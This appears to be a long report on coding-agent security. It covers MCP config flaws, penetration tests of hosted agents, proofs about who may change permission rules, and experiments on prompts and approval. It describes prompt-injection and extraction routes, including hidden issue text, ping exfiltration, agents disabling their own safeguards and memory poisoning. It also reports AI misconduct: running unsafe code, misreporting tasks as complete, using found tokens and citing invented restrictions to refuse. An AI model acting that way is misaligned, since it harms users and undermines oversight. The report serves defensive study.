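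Anthropic rejected the TrustFall report, so the teams that run these builds have to fix the problem themselves. Utevsky recommends running the agent only on branches whose changes people have already reviewed and, like OWASP, keeping deployment keys away from the job. He also suggests a check that blocks any proposed change to `.mcp.json` until a person has looked at it. Checking only the settings file would miss the problem in builds, because the component has already approved the servers.

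### Penetration tests of two hosted agents

The CVE cases all concern agents that run on the user's own computer or build server. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes authorised attempts to break into two proprietary agent products that ran in the cloud. The IBM Research team carried out these penetration tests in 2025 and does not name the products.

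One product was an assistant that diagnoses bugs on GitHub and proposes fixes. A developer starts it by adding a special tag to an issue. The assistant reads the issue and all its comments and works on a copy of the repository. The testers had the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and an isolated deployment to attack. They say this access only sped up the work, and that a determined outsider could have learned similar things from the assistant's visible output.

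The assistant could run only the shell commands on an allowlist. Its developers built the list from commands the assistant often used in benchmark tests, leaving out those they considered dangerous. Several commands on the list can start other programs through little-known features, and the filter blocked only some of these features. As a result, someone with permission only to open issues could run code on the hosting platform once a developer had tagged their issue.

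The assistant's container did little to limit the damage. The testers opened a connection from it to an outside server and found that the container could reach internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of subscribed repositories. An attack that began with an issue in one repository could therefore expose code from others.

The filter also skipped the denylist when a command matched the allowlist, so an attacker could append a forbidden command to a permitted one. Claude Code's documented order avoids this mistake by putting deny rules first, but its built-in list of harmless commands once included `ping`, a tool for testing network connections. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how injected text could use `ping` to leak secrets through the address lookup that precedes the test. Rehberger published that case, CVE-2025-55284, in August 2025.

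The other product the IBM team tested was a platform on which customers build chatbot agents from a library of tools. Two of the tools ran arbitrary Python code on the provider's servers. Because the platform was meant for development, the provider had imposed few restrictions and expected customers to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran it. A debugging interface also let users run their own tools directly, without involving a model.

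The testers found certificates and internal service addresses inside that container. Nothing restricted outbound connections. Files also persisted between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

Eykholt and colleagues found that both products let agents run arbitrary code with excess privileges, unrestricted access to the container's files and an open internet connection. The testers got in through different flaws in each product, and a better command filter would have helped with only one product. Tighter limits on file access and outgoing connections would have reduced the damage in both.

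A single team tested only two products, so the results can't support an estimate of how common such weaknesses are. But the team also interviewed the developers, and their answers, which CVE records never include, help explain why the access was so wide. The developers had assumed that the existing cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had hosted ordinary applications before. But its monitoring did not flag the attacks because they came from a trusted internal service.

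To see whether agent security had improved since the tests, the team studied OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. They found many layers of protection, including container sandboxes for tools. By default, however, OpenClaw's main session ran outside the sandbox, usually with the user's privileges, and could reach the agent's own code and configuration. A prompt injection could in theory make OpenClaw disable its own protections, much as in the Copilot and Amp cases. The team presents this as a consequence of the design and does not report carrying out such an attack.

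### Whether the user had accepted the risk

Anthropic's security team declined the TrustFall report because it considers the trust dialog the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration. By Utevsky's account, the team holds that a user who accepts the dialog has consented to the project's settings and its MCP servers. CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because code ran before the user accepted, whereas in TrustFall the code runs afterwards, as designed. Utevsky doesn't dispute this boundary, but he objects that users don't know what they are consenting to.

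Anthropic's position is reasonable for a developer who was going to run the project anyway. Building or testing a project executes its code, and with the sandbox off, that code has the same access as an MCP server. An attacker who controls the repository could put the hostile code in the build script instead. The position is much weaker for someone who opens an unfamiliar repository to have the agent explain it before deciding whether to run anything. In Manual mode, this user would expect to approve the first command, but the MCP server has already started by then.

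The wording of the dialog matters most to that second user. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code and let users trust the folder with MCP servers disabled. The dialog that Utevsky tested asks, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and says that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". A user can fairly infer that code may run, but the text doesn't indicate that a separate program will start at once or that it can read files far outside the folder. The option to leave the servers off is also gone. Only the older dialog supports Anthropic's argument from consent fairly well.

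When a project file requested bypass mode in the tested version, the user got a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. MCP servers had no comparable warning, although they can do at least as much damage without the model requesting anything. This contrast makes the omission of an MCP warning harder to defend. Anthropic replied that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the extra warning is additional protection on one of them. That may explain the difference, but users can't tell from the dialog that it exists. The dialog may have improved since, because Anthropic's current documentation describes one that lists a shared project's allow rules.

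Nobody sees a dialog during an automated build. If anyone consented, it was the person who set up the workflow, perhaps months before a stranger proposed a hostile change.

The developers of the GitHub assistant that IBM tested made a broader claim than Anthropic did. They told the testers that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The tests undercut this claim, because GitHub's formatting can hide passages of an issue that remain in the raw text the assistant reads. A developer could therefore read every visible word of an issue, tag it in good faith and trigger instructions that never appeared on the screen.

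GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin also puts responsibility on the user. After finding that Copilot Chat's agent mode could be tricked through outside data, he wrote that "we need to carefully monitor the actions performed by the model", as The Stack reported. Monitoring actions is more useful than reading the input, since the user can at least see a shell command when the harness prompts for approval. But it doesn't help if the agent has already turned off these prompts or a server has started without one.

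Better wording in the dialogs would help, though probably not enough. Gemini CLI's dialog was the most informative of the four because it named the servers. But whoever writes the configuration chooses those names, and Utevsky notes that an attacker would pick something ordinary like "linter". Adversa later found that a link could open Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server with a command so long that part of it scrolled out of view. In Claude Code, an administrator can avoid relying on the dialog by setting `enableAllProjectMcpServers` to false in managed settings and listing the permitted servers there.

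## Formal analysis of who may change an agent's rules

In the Copilot, Cursor and Amp flaws, injected text led an agent to loosen its own rules by editing a settings file. The harness can also rewrite the rules on behalf of a person or program that is only supposed to answer approval prompts. Few people want to approve every command in a long session, so Claude Code can take answers from a plugin that vets tool calls, a team's approval service, an application that embeds the agent, or a phone app that controls the session remotely.

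An answer to a permission request can also change the agent's permissions. A user who chooses "always allow" expects the harness to save a rule, and answers from plugins and remote services can make such changes too. Anthropic's hooks reference lists updates that add, replace or remove permission rules, change the permission mode, or add or remove working directories. An update lasts for the session or is saved in the local, project or user settings file, but it can't change managed settings. Anthropic's guarantee that deny rules still apply after an approval also covers these answers.

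*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee holds for each decision but not over a whole run, because a party trusted only to answer prompts can remove the operator's deny rules. Anthropic had already repaired the check on single decisions. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026, version 2.1.110 fixed a case in which a hook rewrote a tool call and the harness did not compare the rewritten call with the deny rules. Fei and colleagues count three such fixes, none of which checks changes to the rules themselves. They then ask which changes a harness can safely accept from a party trusted only to answer prompts.

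### The safety condition

A policy, R, is the collection of rules in force. Several checks may use the same policy. In Claude Code, the permission check uses it to refuse tool calls, and the sandbox uses it to determine which files commands can read or write and which hosts they can contact. The denied set, M(R), contains every action that at least one of these checks refuses. Ask rules do not add actions to M(R), because the party that answers the prompts can itself approve the calls those rules cover.

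A run starts from the operator's policy, R0. Each answer may propose an update, and a filter in the harness accepts or rejects it. The filter is safe if every policy R that a run can reach satisfies

M(R) ⊇ M(R0)

The condition means that everything the operator's starting rules denied stays denied, whatever updates arrive and in whatever order, though updates may add to the denied set. It also covers later sessions, because an update saved to a settings file outlasts the session that produced it.

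### Four updates to a small policy

Suppose an operator allows `npm run test`, denies reads of `.env`, and turns on a sandbox whose list of permitted hosts is empty. M(R0) then includes reads of `.env` by the agent's file tools, reads of `.env` by sandboxed commands, and connections from those commands to any host. Someone who answers prompts proposes one of these updates:

| Update | Effect on the denied set | Safe to accept? |
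|---|---|---|
| Add a rule that denies `curl` | Gains `curl` commands | Yes |
| Remove the rule that denies reading `.env` | Loses reads of `.env`, by file tools and by sandboxed commands | No |
| Replace the deny list with a single rule that denies `curl` | Gains `curl` commands, loses reads of `.env` | No |
| Allow the host `example.com` | Loses connections to `example.com` | No |

The replacement is easy to mistake for a restriction. Fei and colleagues found that Claude Code's own validator, which classifies updates by their form, labels it "restrictive" even though the replacement deletes every deny rule missing from the new list. The validator labels the removal of a deny rule "widening", but the harness applies the removal by default.

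The added host is dangerous for a different reason. The network sandbox blocks every host that is not on its list, so each new entry unblocks a host. An allow rule for edits outside the project also widens the sandbox's write limits. A designer thinking only of the permission check, where deny rules override allow rules, would consider any new allow rule harmless.

### The bound without a record of authors

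Claude Code stores each rule as a line of text without recording who wrote it. Fei and colleagues prove that, under this arrangement, a filter that can read the current rules is safe if and only if every update u it accepts satisfies M(u(R)) ⊇ M(R), where R is the current policy and u(R) is the policy after the update. A filter that examines only the update must meet this condition for every possible R.

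The proof has two parts. First, if no accepted update shrinks the denied set, no sequence of them can. Second, suppose the filter accepts an update that removes a denial. The filter can't distinguish between rules added by earlier answers and rules the operator wrote at the start. If the operator wrote all of the current rules, the update has lifted one of the operator's restrictions. The bound is inconvenient because a plugin can't withdraw even a restriction that it added itself.

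A filter that reads the current rules can safely accept the deletion of a deny rule if the remaining deny rules cover everything that rule covered. Checking this exactly can be slow, because the filter may have to consider combinations of rules. In Claude Code's path rules, `?` matches one character, `*` matches any text without a slash, and `**` matches any text at all. The rule `a*`, which denies every file whose name begins with "a", covers the same files as `a` and `a?*` together, though neither covers them all alone. Fei and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-hard once patterns mix two kinds of wildcard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

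With only one kind of wildcard, a single remaining rule must cover the whole deleted pattern, so the filter can test the rules one by one. This is enough for command rules. For path rules, the paper's approximation also looks for a single covering rule and sometimes rejects a harmless deletion.

### The bound with a record of authors

If the harness labels every rule with its author, each party can remove its own restrictions. The filter accepts an update u only if M(u(R)_c) ⊇ M(R_c) for every party c other than the sender, where R_c is the set of rules that c wrote. No one can then weaken another party's denials, including the operator's.

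A plugin could remove an operator's restriction under a looser test that lets a party lift a denial whenever its own rules are the only ones behind it. The plugin would add a copy of the operator's deny rule, delete the original while the copy kept the action denied, and then delete the copy. Each step passes the looser test, but the stricter test blocks the deletion of the original.

The harness can enforce the bound with little computation by letting each party delete or replace only rules that carry its own label. This avoids the hard problem of comparing patterns. It works only if the parties can't alter the labels and each party has a different one. If two plugins share a label, the harness can't let the first remove its own rules and still protect the second's.

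Labels don't protect the list of permitted hosts, because once anyone adds a host, the sandbox allows it for everyone. The harness must therefore reject the addition or take the list from a source that no answer can change.

### The repair and the interim measures

Fei and colleagues modified local copies of Claude Code to check rule updates at the one step that all answers pass through. The check rejects any update that removes or replaces deny rules, or that adds an allow rule the sandbox would use. Other "always allow" answers still work. When the check rejects an update, it rejects the whole answer, because the other party never agreed to the approval without the update. In 42 runs of the modified program, the operator's rules and the sandbox held.

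This repair preserves denials, but a saved update can still remove prompts. For example, an update that switches the mode to acceptEdits leaves every deny rule in place, yet in the next session the agent edits files without asking the operator. A stricter version ranks outcomes from least to most strict (allow, prompt, deny) and rejects any saved update that makes a call's outcome less strict. Claude Code already contains an unused answer mode that drops rule removals and limits additions to the current session.

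Until Anthropic changes the program, operators can keep their deny rules in managed settings or in a settings file passed on the command line. In the tests, the answer that removed a deny rule from the user's settings file did not remove one from managed settings. Operators can also restrict the sandbox to hosts that managed settings allow.

An administrator can also limit who answers. Anthropic documents `allowManagedHooksOnly`, which blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins, and `allowedHttpHookUrls`, which restricts the addresses that hooks can call. Both settings apply to hooks, so they presumably don't limit a phone app that answers through Anthropic's Remote Control.

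Fei and colleagues report no response from Anthropic. The weakness was still present in version 2.1.327, the latest version when they wrote, and Anthropic's hooks reference from late November 2026 still lists removal and replacement among the permitted updates. The team found a related problem in opencode, an open-source coding agent. Opencode's security policy describes the permission system as a usability feature rather than a security boundary, but its development branch has since adopted a safe way of saving answers.

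### Predictions for thirteen designs

The proofs need no experiment, but such a simple model may not describe real products. Fei and colleagues tested it on thirteen permission designs in ten agent systems. They predicted whether the operator's denials would survive in each design from three facts: what an outside party may change, how each check combines matching rules, and whether the system records authors. All thirteen predictions were correct. Five designs were safe and seven were not. In Codex, the permission check kept the operator's denials but the sandbox did not, because a command that matches a saved allow rule can run outside the sandbox.

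The team ran nine of the designs and checked the other four against source code or a policy model. They had read the code before making their predictions, which makes the agreement between predictions and results less impressive. But for five designs in Codex, Gemini CLI, opencode and Goose, they wrote down the prediction and the criterion for passing before the first run.

Several of these designs save an "always" answer as an allow rule that covers more than the approved call. According to the theory, this is safe only if the saved rule does not outrank any of the operator's deny rules. Codex's permission check meets this condition because it applies the strictest matching rule. opencode 1.19 applies the last matching rule and places saved answers after the operator's rules, so an approval to delete one file could override a ban on deleting whole directories.

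The most exacting test of the theory used Gemini CLI. When the operator enables saving across sessions, Gemini CLI saves answers at priority 950, while the user's rules can have any priority up to 999. Because a denial wins ties, the theory predicts that a deny rule in the user's settings will fail below 950 and hold at 950 or above. The team tested eight priorities, with six runs at each, and the result changed exactly at 950.

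They also compared seven filters in 20,000 random runs of a simulation of Claude Code's settings, in which three parties sent updates and could work together. The filters that met the bounds kept every restriction. A filter that guarded only the deny rules lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the runs, and Claude Code's existing behaviour lost some restriction in more than half. These fractions depend on how the simulation generated its updates, so they don't estimate how often operators lose restrictions in practice.

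Two of the safe filters lost restrictions, in 238 and 51 runs, when the team had them check all the settings files together. For instance, a deny rule in one project's file made a deletion from the user's file look harmless, but other projects never load that project's file. The filter has to check each combination of files that a session might use.

### How many relays and plugins send rule changes

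A relay is a tool that forwards an agent's prompts to a phone, web page or chat. Fei and colleagues read the code of 70 relays for Claude Code. Five accept rule changes written at the remote end, including the removal of deny rules. One of these is Anthropic's Remote Control, where the remote party is whoever controls the user's claude.ai account. Another 25 let the remote side choose only among changes that the harness or relay proposes, 37 forward only the decision, and the team couldn't classify the other three. They selected open-source tools by popularity, and the number of tools doesn't measure how many sessions are exposed.

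The plugin survey is mainly useful for judging what the repair would break. Of 2,227 plugins from Anthropic's community marketplace, 253 have a type of hook that can answer a prompt, but only two send rule changes. Both choose from Claude Code's suggestions and would keep working under the repair. Private plugins, which the survey doesn't cover, may behave differently.

### Tamper resistance and the limits of the model

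The safety condition is a form of tamper resistance, the principle that the Amp flaw violated. Fei and colleagues cite a 1972 planning study by J. P. Anderson, which required the component that checks every access to be tamperproof. Later systems distinguish between using a policy and changing it. SELinux, a security layer for Linux, has separate operations for requesting a decision and loading a new policy. Kubernetes, which manages containers, lets users create a role only if they already hold the permissions it grants.

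*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* likewise places the policy inside the trusted part of an agent system, where outside content can't expand permissions on its own. Locking the settings file against the agent isn't enough, because the harness makes the change itself. Other stored state needs protection as well as permission rules. In one attack the paper analyses, a hostile document planted instructions in ChatGPT's stored memories, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. Fei and colleagues suggest extending their check to hook settings, MCP server settings and instruction files.

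The condition preserves R0 whether or not R0 was a sensible policy. If an operator has written no deny rules and left the sandbox off, M(R0) is empty and every update satisfies the condition. The analysis is therefore of little use to an operator who has accepted permissive defaults.

Fei and colleagues also assume that the harness, the operating system and the administrator are trustworthy, since anyone who controls the host can change the policy directly. Their analysis excludes prompt injection that steers the model's tool calls. If the operator's rules permit a harmful call, the agent can make it without violating the condition.

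The model also leaves out vendor updates, because it treats the checks as fixed. In version 2.1.113, Anthropic made deny rules for shell commands match commands wrapped in programs such as `sudo`. This enlarged the denied set of existing policies without changing any of their rules, and another release could shrink it the same way.

A filter that rejected every update would also be safe by this definition, but not very useful. *Agenra* (2026) addresses both concerns for developers who revise an agent's policy. Its checks, which its authors proved correct with the proof-checking program Lean, establish that a revision keeps every declared workflow running and allows no forbidden effect. A revision can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, raising the number of times an agent may send a report breaks no workflow but permits a second send. On 51 revisions that the authors wrote,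 the checks certified all 21 that preserved the intended behaviour and none of the 30 that didn't. A small, hand-written set is weak evidence of how the checks would perform on the revisions that developers make in practice.

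## Experiments on system prompts as a security control

The proofs about permission rules apply only to restrictions that the harness enforces. Many deployers instead put restrictions in the system prompt or in a project instruction file such as CLAUDE.md. A sentence takes seconds to write and can describe a kind of harm that no list of command patterns would cover. But someone may get the agent to reveal the prompt, other text may override it, or its wording may lead the agent to do more than the deployer intended.

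### Disclosure of the prompt

*Just Ask* (2026) reports that a code agent extracted system prompts from all 41 models tested on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers. Extraction took 2.8 turns of conversation on average. Simple techniques were enough for 86% of the extractions, and only leading closed-source models required more elaborate ones. The success rate may be overstated because a model can invent a plausible prompt. Ruling this out requires a comparison with the original, which vendors often keep private.

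Instructions to keep something confidential help, but not reliably. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, partly on whether they protected information that the system prompt told them not to reveal. When a user's request conflicted with such a restriction, the models complied with the restriction in 82.0% of tests on average. GPT 5.4 scored 95.5% and Qwen 3 235B scored 56.0%.

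OWASP includes system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the main risks in applications built on language models. It says a system prompt should hold no secrets and enforce no access control, because authorisation needs a deterministic check outside the model. For example, a shop's prompt might require a manager's approval for refunds above $500. If the payment system checks for the approval, a customer who extracts the prompt gains little beyond knowing the threshold. If only the prompt enforces the limit, the customer learns which instruction to try to persuade the model to ignore.

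For coding agents, OWASP advises keeping secrets in environment variables or a vault, and never in project files that AI tools can read. This rules out CLAUDE.md. But environment variables protect secrets only partly when an agent has a shell, because its commands can usually read them. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, left four vendors' API keys in the test environment by mistake, and in one run the agent listed its environment and printed all four.

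### Conflicts with users and tool output

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) traces the usual way of handling conflicting instructions to 2024, when Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy in which models rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. Early benchmarks such as IHEval and Control Illusion found that models often failed to follow this ranking. In Control Illusion, a phrase such as "CEO requires" in a user's message influenced models more than the system role did.

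For the more recent *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer generated 499 scenarios in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt, and 1,824 in which text returned by a tool conflicts with the user's task. They ran every scenario five times on each configuration. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user's request in 84.6% of tests, and the user's task over the tool text in 69.6%.

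A model can do well on one kind of conflict and badly on the other. Grok 4.20 upheld the system prompt in 92.7% of tests but resisted tool text in only 61.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the tool text in every scenario, while Qwen 3 235B did so in 5.4%. Opus 4.6's perfect score may not hold against a real attacker, because the benchmark presents its injected text in four fixed ways and an attacker can keep trying others.

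The averages also mix serious rules with harmless ones about formatting. Tool text telling an agent to close other people's support tickets failed in 94.0% of tests, but text telling it to change the language of its reply failed in only 45.9%. Models obeyed the broadest system prompt ban least often. They followed a ban on all tools in 53.2% of tests, compared with 89.5% for a ban on one named tool. A deployer who writes "do not use any tools" but leaves the tools connected therefore takes a considerable risk.

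Firmer wording often helps models follow the rules in a system prompt. When McCauley and colleagues added clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, average compliance when users tried to do so rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. The score fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed an exact refusal, but models then had to give that refusal to pass, so they may not have broken the original rule more often.

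A detailed warning about prompt injection raised average resistance to tool text from 63.4% to 76.2%, but the benefit varied widely by model. Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same level and reached only 35.2%. Wording that worked on one model may therefore not protect another.

Laddha and colleagues tried to find out why models follow other instructions over the system prompt. They gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions from an operator, a repository's configuration, a user, a tool result and a saved note, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. They kept the text of each instruction fixed and varied its position, its label and the type of message that carried it.

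When later instructions conflicted with an operator's policy at the start of the system message, the Qwen models followed the policy in 6% to 42% of cases, depending on the model and whether its reasoning mode was on. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the instruction hierarchy, followed the policy in 63% and 76% of cases. These figures exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

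When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the same policy worked better as a labelled user message than in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Placing the policy beside the tool definitions, which are also in the system message, may partly explain the difference. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that the system role protects a rule. Commercial models may behave differently, and most of the tested instructions were a single line.

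Users would rarely notice when a model followed a conflicting instruction instead of a policy. In a keyword search by Laddha and colleagues, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged.

There is less evidence on long prompts and long lists of rules. Laddha and colleagues varied the number of instructions from two to twelve and found no consistent effect, but they tested only ten sets of instructions. In a separate test, they placed the policy in a realistic operator prompt of about 200 words and the competing instruction in other realistic text. gpt-oss then followed the policy over the competing instruction 15 to 30 percentage points less often, while results on Qwen were mixed.

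Long sessions may cause more trouble than long prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects bug reports from users. In one, Claude Code dropped CLAUDE.md rules as its context window filled up. In another, the agent repeatedly edited infrastructure files despite more than 30 pages of rules. These reports show that the failure can happen but not how often, because users don't file reports when an agent follows its instructions.

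### How wording changes what an agent does with its tools

Even when nothing contradicts a prompt, its wording affects how freely an agent uses its tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured this effect in six models with simulated tools in areas such as finance, law and infrastructure. They kept the role and tools the same and changed only a few sentences at the end of the system prompt. The neutral version told the model to use the available tools to help the user, as an ordinary default prompt might. A cautious version also told it to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool. A third version told it to call tools proactively, since "it is better to have data and not need it".

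The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call. All the requests were for forbidden data, and most used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Model | Encourages tool use | Neutral | Asks for an authorisation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74 | 80 | 95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 31 | 73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24 | 33 | 57 |
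| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50 | 21 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 30 | 64 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15 | 23 | 60 |

Every model did better with the cautious prompt than with the neutral one, though five of the six still attempted forbidden calls in more than a quarter of runs. The differences between models are harder to interpret because a run with no tool calls counts as safe, and Claude called no tools in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one tool call, between 11% and 24% were safe for each of the six models. DeepSeek's odd result has a similar explanation, since it called fewer tools when the prompt encouraged it to use them.

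Legitimate requests are a better test of a prompt that grants too much by accident. Across the six models, these requests led to forbidden calls in 1.8% of runs under the neutral prompt and 7.7% under the encouraging one. A deployer might add the encouraging sentences to get fuller answers, without thinking of them as permissions.

Reading the agent's replies is a poor way to check whether a prompt works. Even with the cautious wording, Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 runs in which a model refused in its final reply after attempting the forbidden call. With the encouraging wording, GPT-5.2 attempted the call in 79% of the runs where it refused.

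*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary requests with no attacker involved. For example, an agent asked for a bank balance might also fetch the transaction history. All seven models called more tools than the literal request required, from 1.18 to 2.39 times as many on average. Human reviewers judged 71% of a sample of the extra calls unwanted and 12% wanted.

Zhang and colleagues then tried five changes to the prompt while keeping the tools fixed. Only a list of exactly the permitted tools removed most of the excess without making the agent skip calls it needed. When the list included a few extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion. Asking the agent to seek clarification also reduced the excess, but the agent then made only 74% of the necessary calls, partly because the benchmark included nobody to answer its questions. The exact list is also the easiest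 of the five prompts to replace, because a deployer who knows it could enforce it in the harness instead.

*Invitations to Search* (2026) tested whether 12 kinds of psychological pressure in system prompts led coding agents to exploit weaknesses in their environment, using about 10,000 trials with seven models. Nine kinds, including offers of economic reward, had no detectable effect, though with 50 trials for each combination the experiment could have missed small effects. The wording that reliably led agents to exploit weaknesses presented the search for hidden ways in as part of the task. A deployer could grant that kind of authority without using any word that looks like a permission.

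A prompt also needs testing with the tools the agent will have. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) kept prompts and policies fixed and found that adding executable tools was enough to produce safety failures. Its tests covered only one simulated domain.

### Project instruction files as policy

Dhuri tested whether a rules file could serve as a security control for coding agents. Dhuri saved copies of the 278-word file under the names each agent looks for, including CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. The agents worked with approval prompts off. Some projects contained temptations, such as a destructive administrative function or a route marked "do not use". A gate, an ordinary program with no model in it, blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service.

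The agents seldom attempted anything forbidden. In 90 runs behind the gate, they made three attempts without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all five. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file of the same length, seven forbidden requests reached the service. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never ran the rules file without the gate at these boundaries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the file alone would have stopped anything. The file may have had some effect, since OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository in all five runs without the file, and the token never reached the service in the runs with it.

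The file unexpectedly lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. One rule required the agent to do exactly what the task asked, while another required it to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The tasks didn't ask for these keys, but Codex followed the second rule. It often reported that a task was complete when its code passed its own tests but failed most of the hidden ones. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri wrote the hidden tests to favour the task's instructions over the rule about keys and ran each combination only once, so the size of the drop may not generalise. But a deployer who keeps adding safety rules could easily create a similar conflict.

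An attacker can also edit an instruction file. OWASP recommends reviewing changes to these files as carefully as changes to the build pipeline, since a malicious line would influence every later session, and says an agent shouldn't modify its own file without a developer's explicit approval. Even after review, the model can still disregard the file's instructions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a bug report in which Claude Code made a commit despite a rule in CLAUDE.md never to commit.

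### One rule in three places

Suppose a coding agent maintains a shop's website and can reach the production database through `psql`, a command-line program for PostgreSQL. The deployer wants it never to delete production data and could express this in any of these ways:

- **Prompt sentence:** "Never delete production data."
- **Deny rule:** `Bash(psql *DELETE*)`, which refuses `psql` commands containing that word.
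- **Database account:** a login that can read, add and update rows, but can't delete them, empty tables or drop tables.

| What the agent attempts | Prompt sentence | Deny rule | Database account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A `psql` command with `DELETE`, by mistake | Probably prevents it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| The same command after a prompt injection | May prevent it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| A Python script that deletes the rows | May prevent it | Does not match | Blocks it |
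| An update that blanks every customer's address | May prevent it | Does not match | Allows it |
| The first command, with an administrator's password from a project file | May prevent it | Blocks it | No effect, since the command uses another account |
| Deletion of the backups in cloud storage | May prevent it | Does not match | No effect |

The prompt sentence is the only measure that could help in every row, because it states what the deployer wants, but it is also the only one that never guarantees anything. The database account has the strongest effect on deletion because the database checks every statement, whether it comes from `psql` or a script. An agent could realistically get around this restriction by using the administrator's password, given that OpenCode used the token in Dhuri's repositories.

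*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compares system prompts with enforced rules in simulated airline and retail services. The agent already had each service's written policy in its system prompt, and the experiments added rules based on that policy to check each tool call. With the prompt alone, 66.3% of the agent's calls that changed data broke the airline policy, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of one clause. With the rules in force, the rate fell to 2.6%. In retail, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agent used a fairly small open-weight model, and a stronger one might have followed the prompt better.

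In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) recorded what five models requested after reading malicious instructions, then submitted each request once with a broad credential and once with permissions limited to the task. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the attacked decisions led to harmful actions with the broad credential, and none did with the limited permissions. The requests were identical in both cases, so the credentials account for the whole difference. However, Hagverdiyev defined the correct permissions for each task in advance, whereas a real deployer has to work them out.

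### Whether prompts are a useful layer

The best argument for putting security instructions in a prompt is that they reduce how often agents attempt forbidden actions. Cartagena and Teixeira found this reduction in all six models, whereas blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often models attempted them. Blocking did reduce leaks of personal data, by 6 to 31 percentage points under the neutral prompt. Fewer attempts also mean fewer chances for a forbidden action to get past an incomplete deny list.

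Prompts can also improve an agent's judgement where a fixed rule wouldn't work. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a security-oriented system prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall, the share of relevant cases it caught, from 52.8% to 98.5%. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so part of the gain could come from the model flagging more cases overall. Adding security language to the user's request as well lowered recall to 85.7%.

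The main argument against relying on prompts is that a prompt injection can defeat written policies, a weakness Wang and colleagues identified. A vendor can also change its part of the prompt in an update, as has happened at xAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Safety language can also mislead honest users. When *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) added a general privacy instruction to the system prompts of four models, the models sometimes justified a refusal by citing restrictions that didn't exist.

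One run in *Mind the GAP* shows how a deployer and a model can each rely on the other to provide a safeguard. Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its reasoning and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It still requested four production credentials because, it reasoned, the tools had their own access controls. The harness blocked the calls in that run, but a deployer who relied on the prompt alone would have had no such controls.

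On this evidence, a deployer should use a prompt to discourage bad attempts, and use the harness or the credentials to enforce any rule that must hold. Turning a written policy into enforced rules takes care, though. Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft their rules, and automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail ones. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login.

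## Experiments on human approval and automated review

Enforced rules and narrow credentials cover only the cases that somebody foresaw. For the remaining calls, a harness can ask a person for approval, have a classifier review the call, or run the command in a sandbox without approval. Researchers have measured how many dangerous calls people and classifiers let through. The evidence on sandboxes is mostly about how many approval prompts they remove.

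### How well people review prompts

High approval rates in Anthropic's usage data are only weak evidence of approval fatigue, people's tendency to pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. An experiment gives better evidence because the researchers know which command is dangerous.

Anthropic published such an experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

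Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

Adding these testers' review to auto mode would have blocked only 6 more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and 110 would have got past both.

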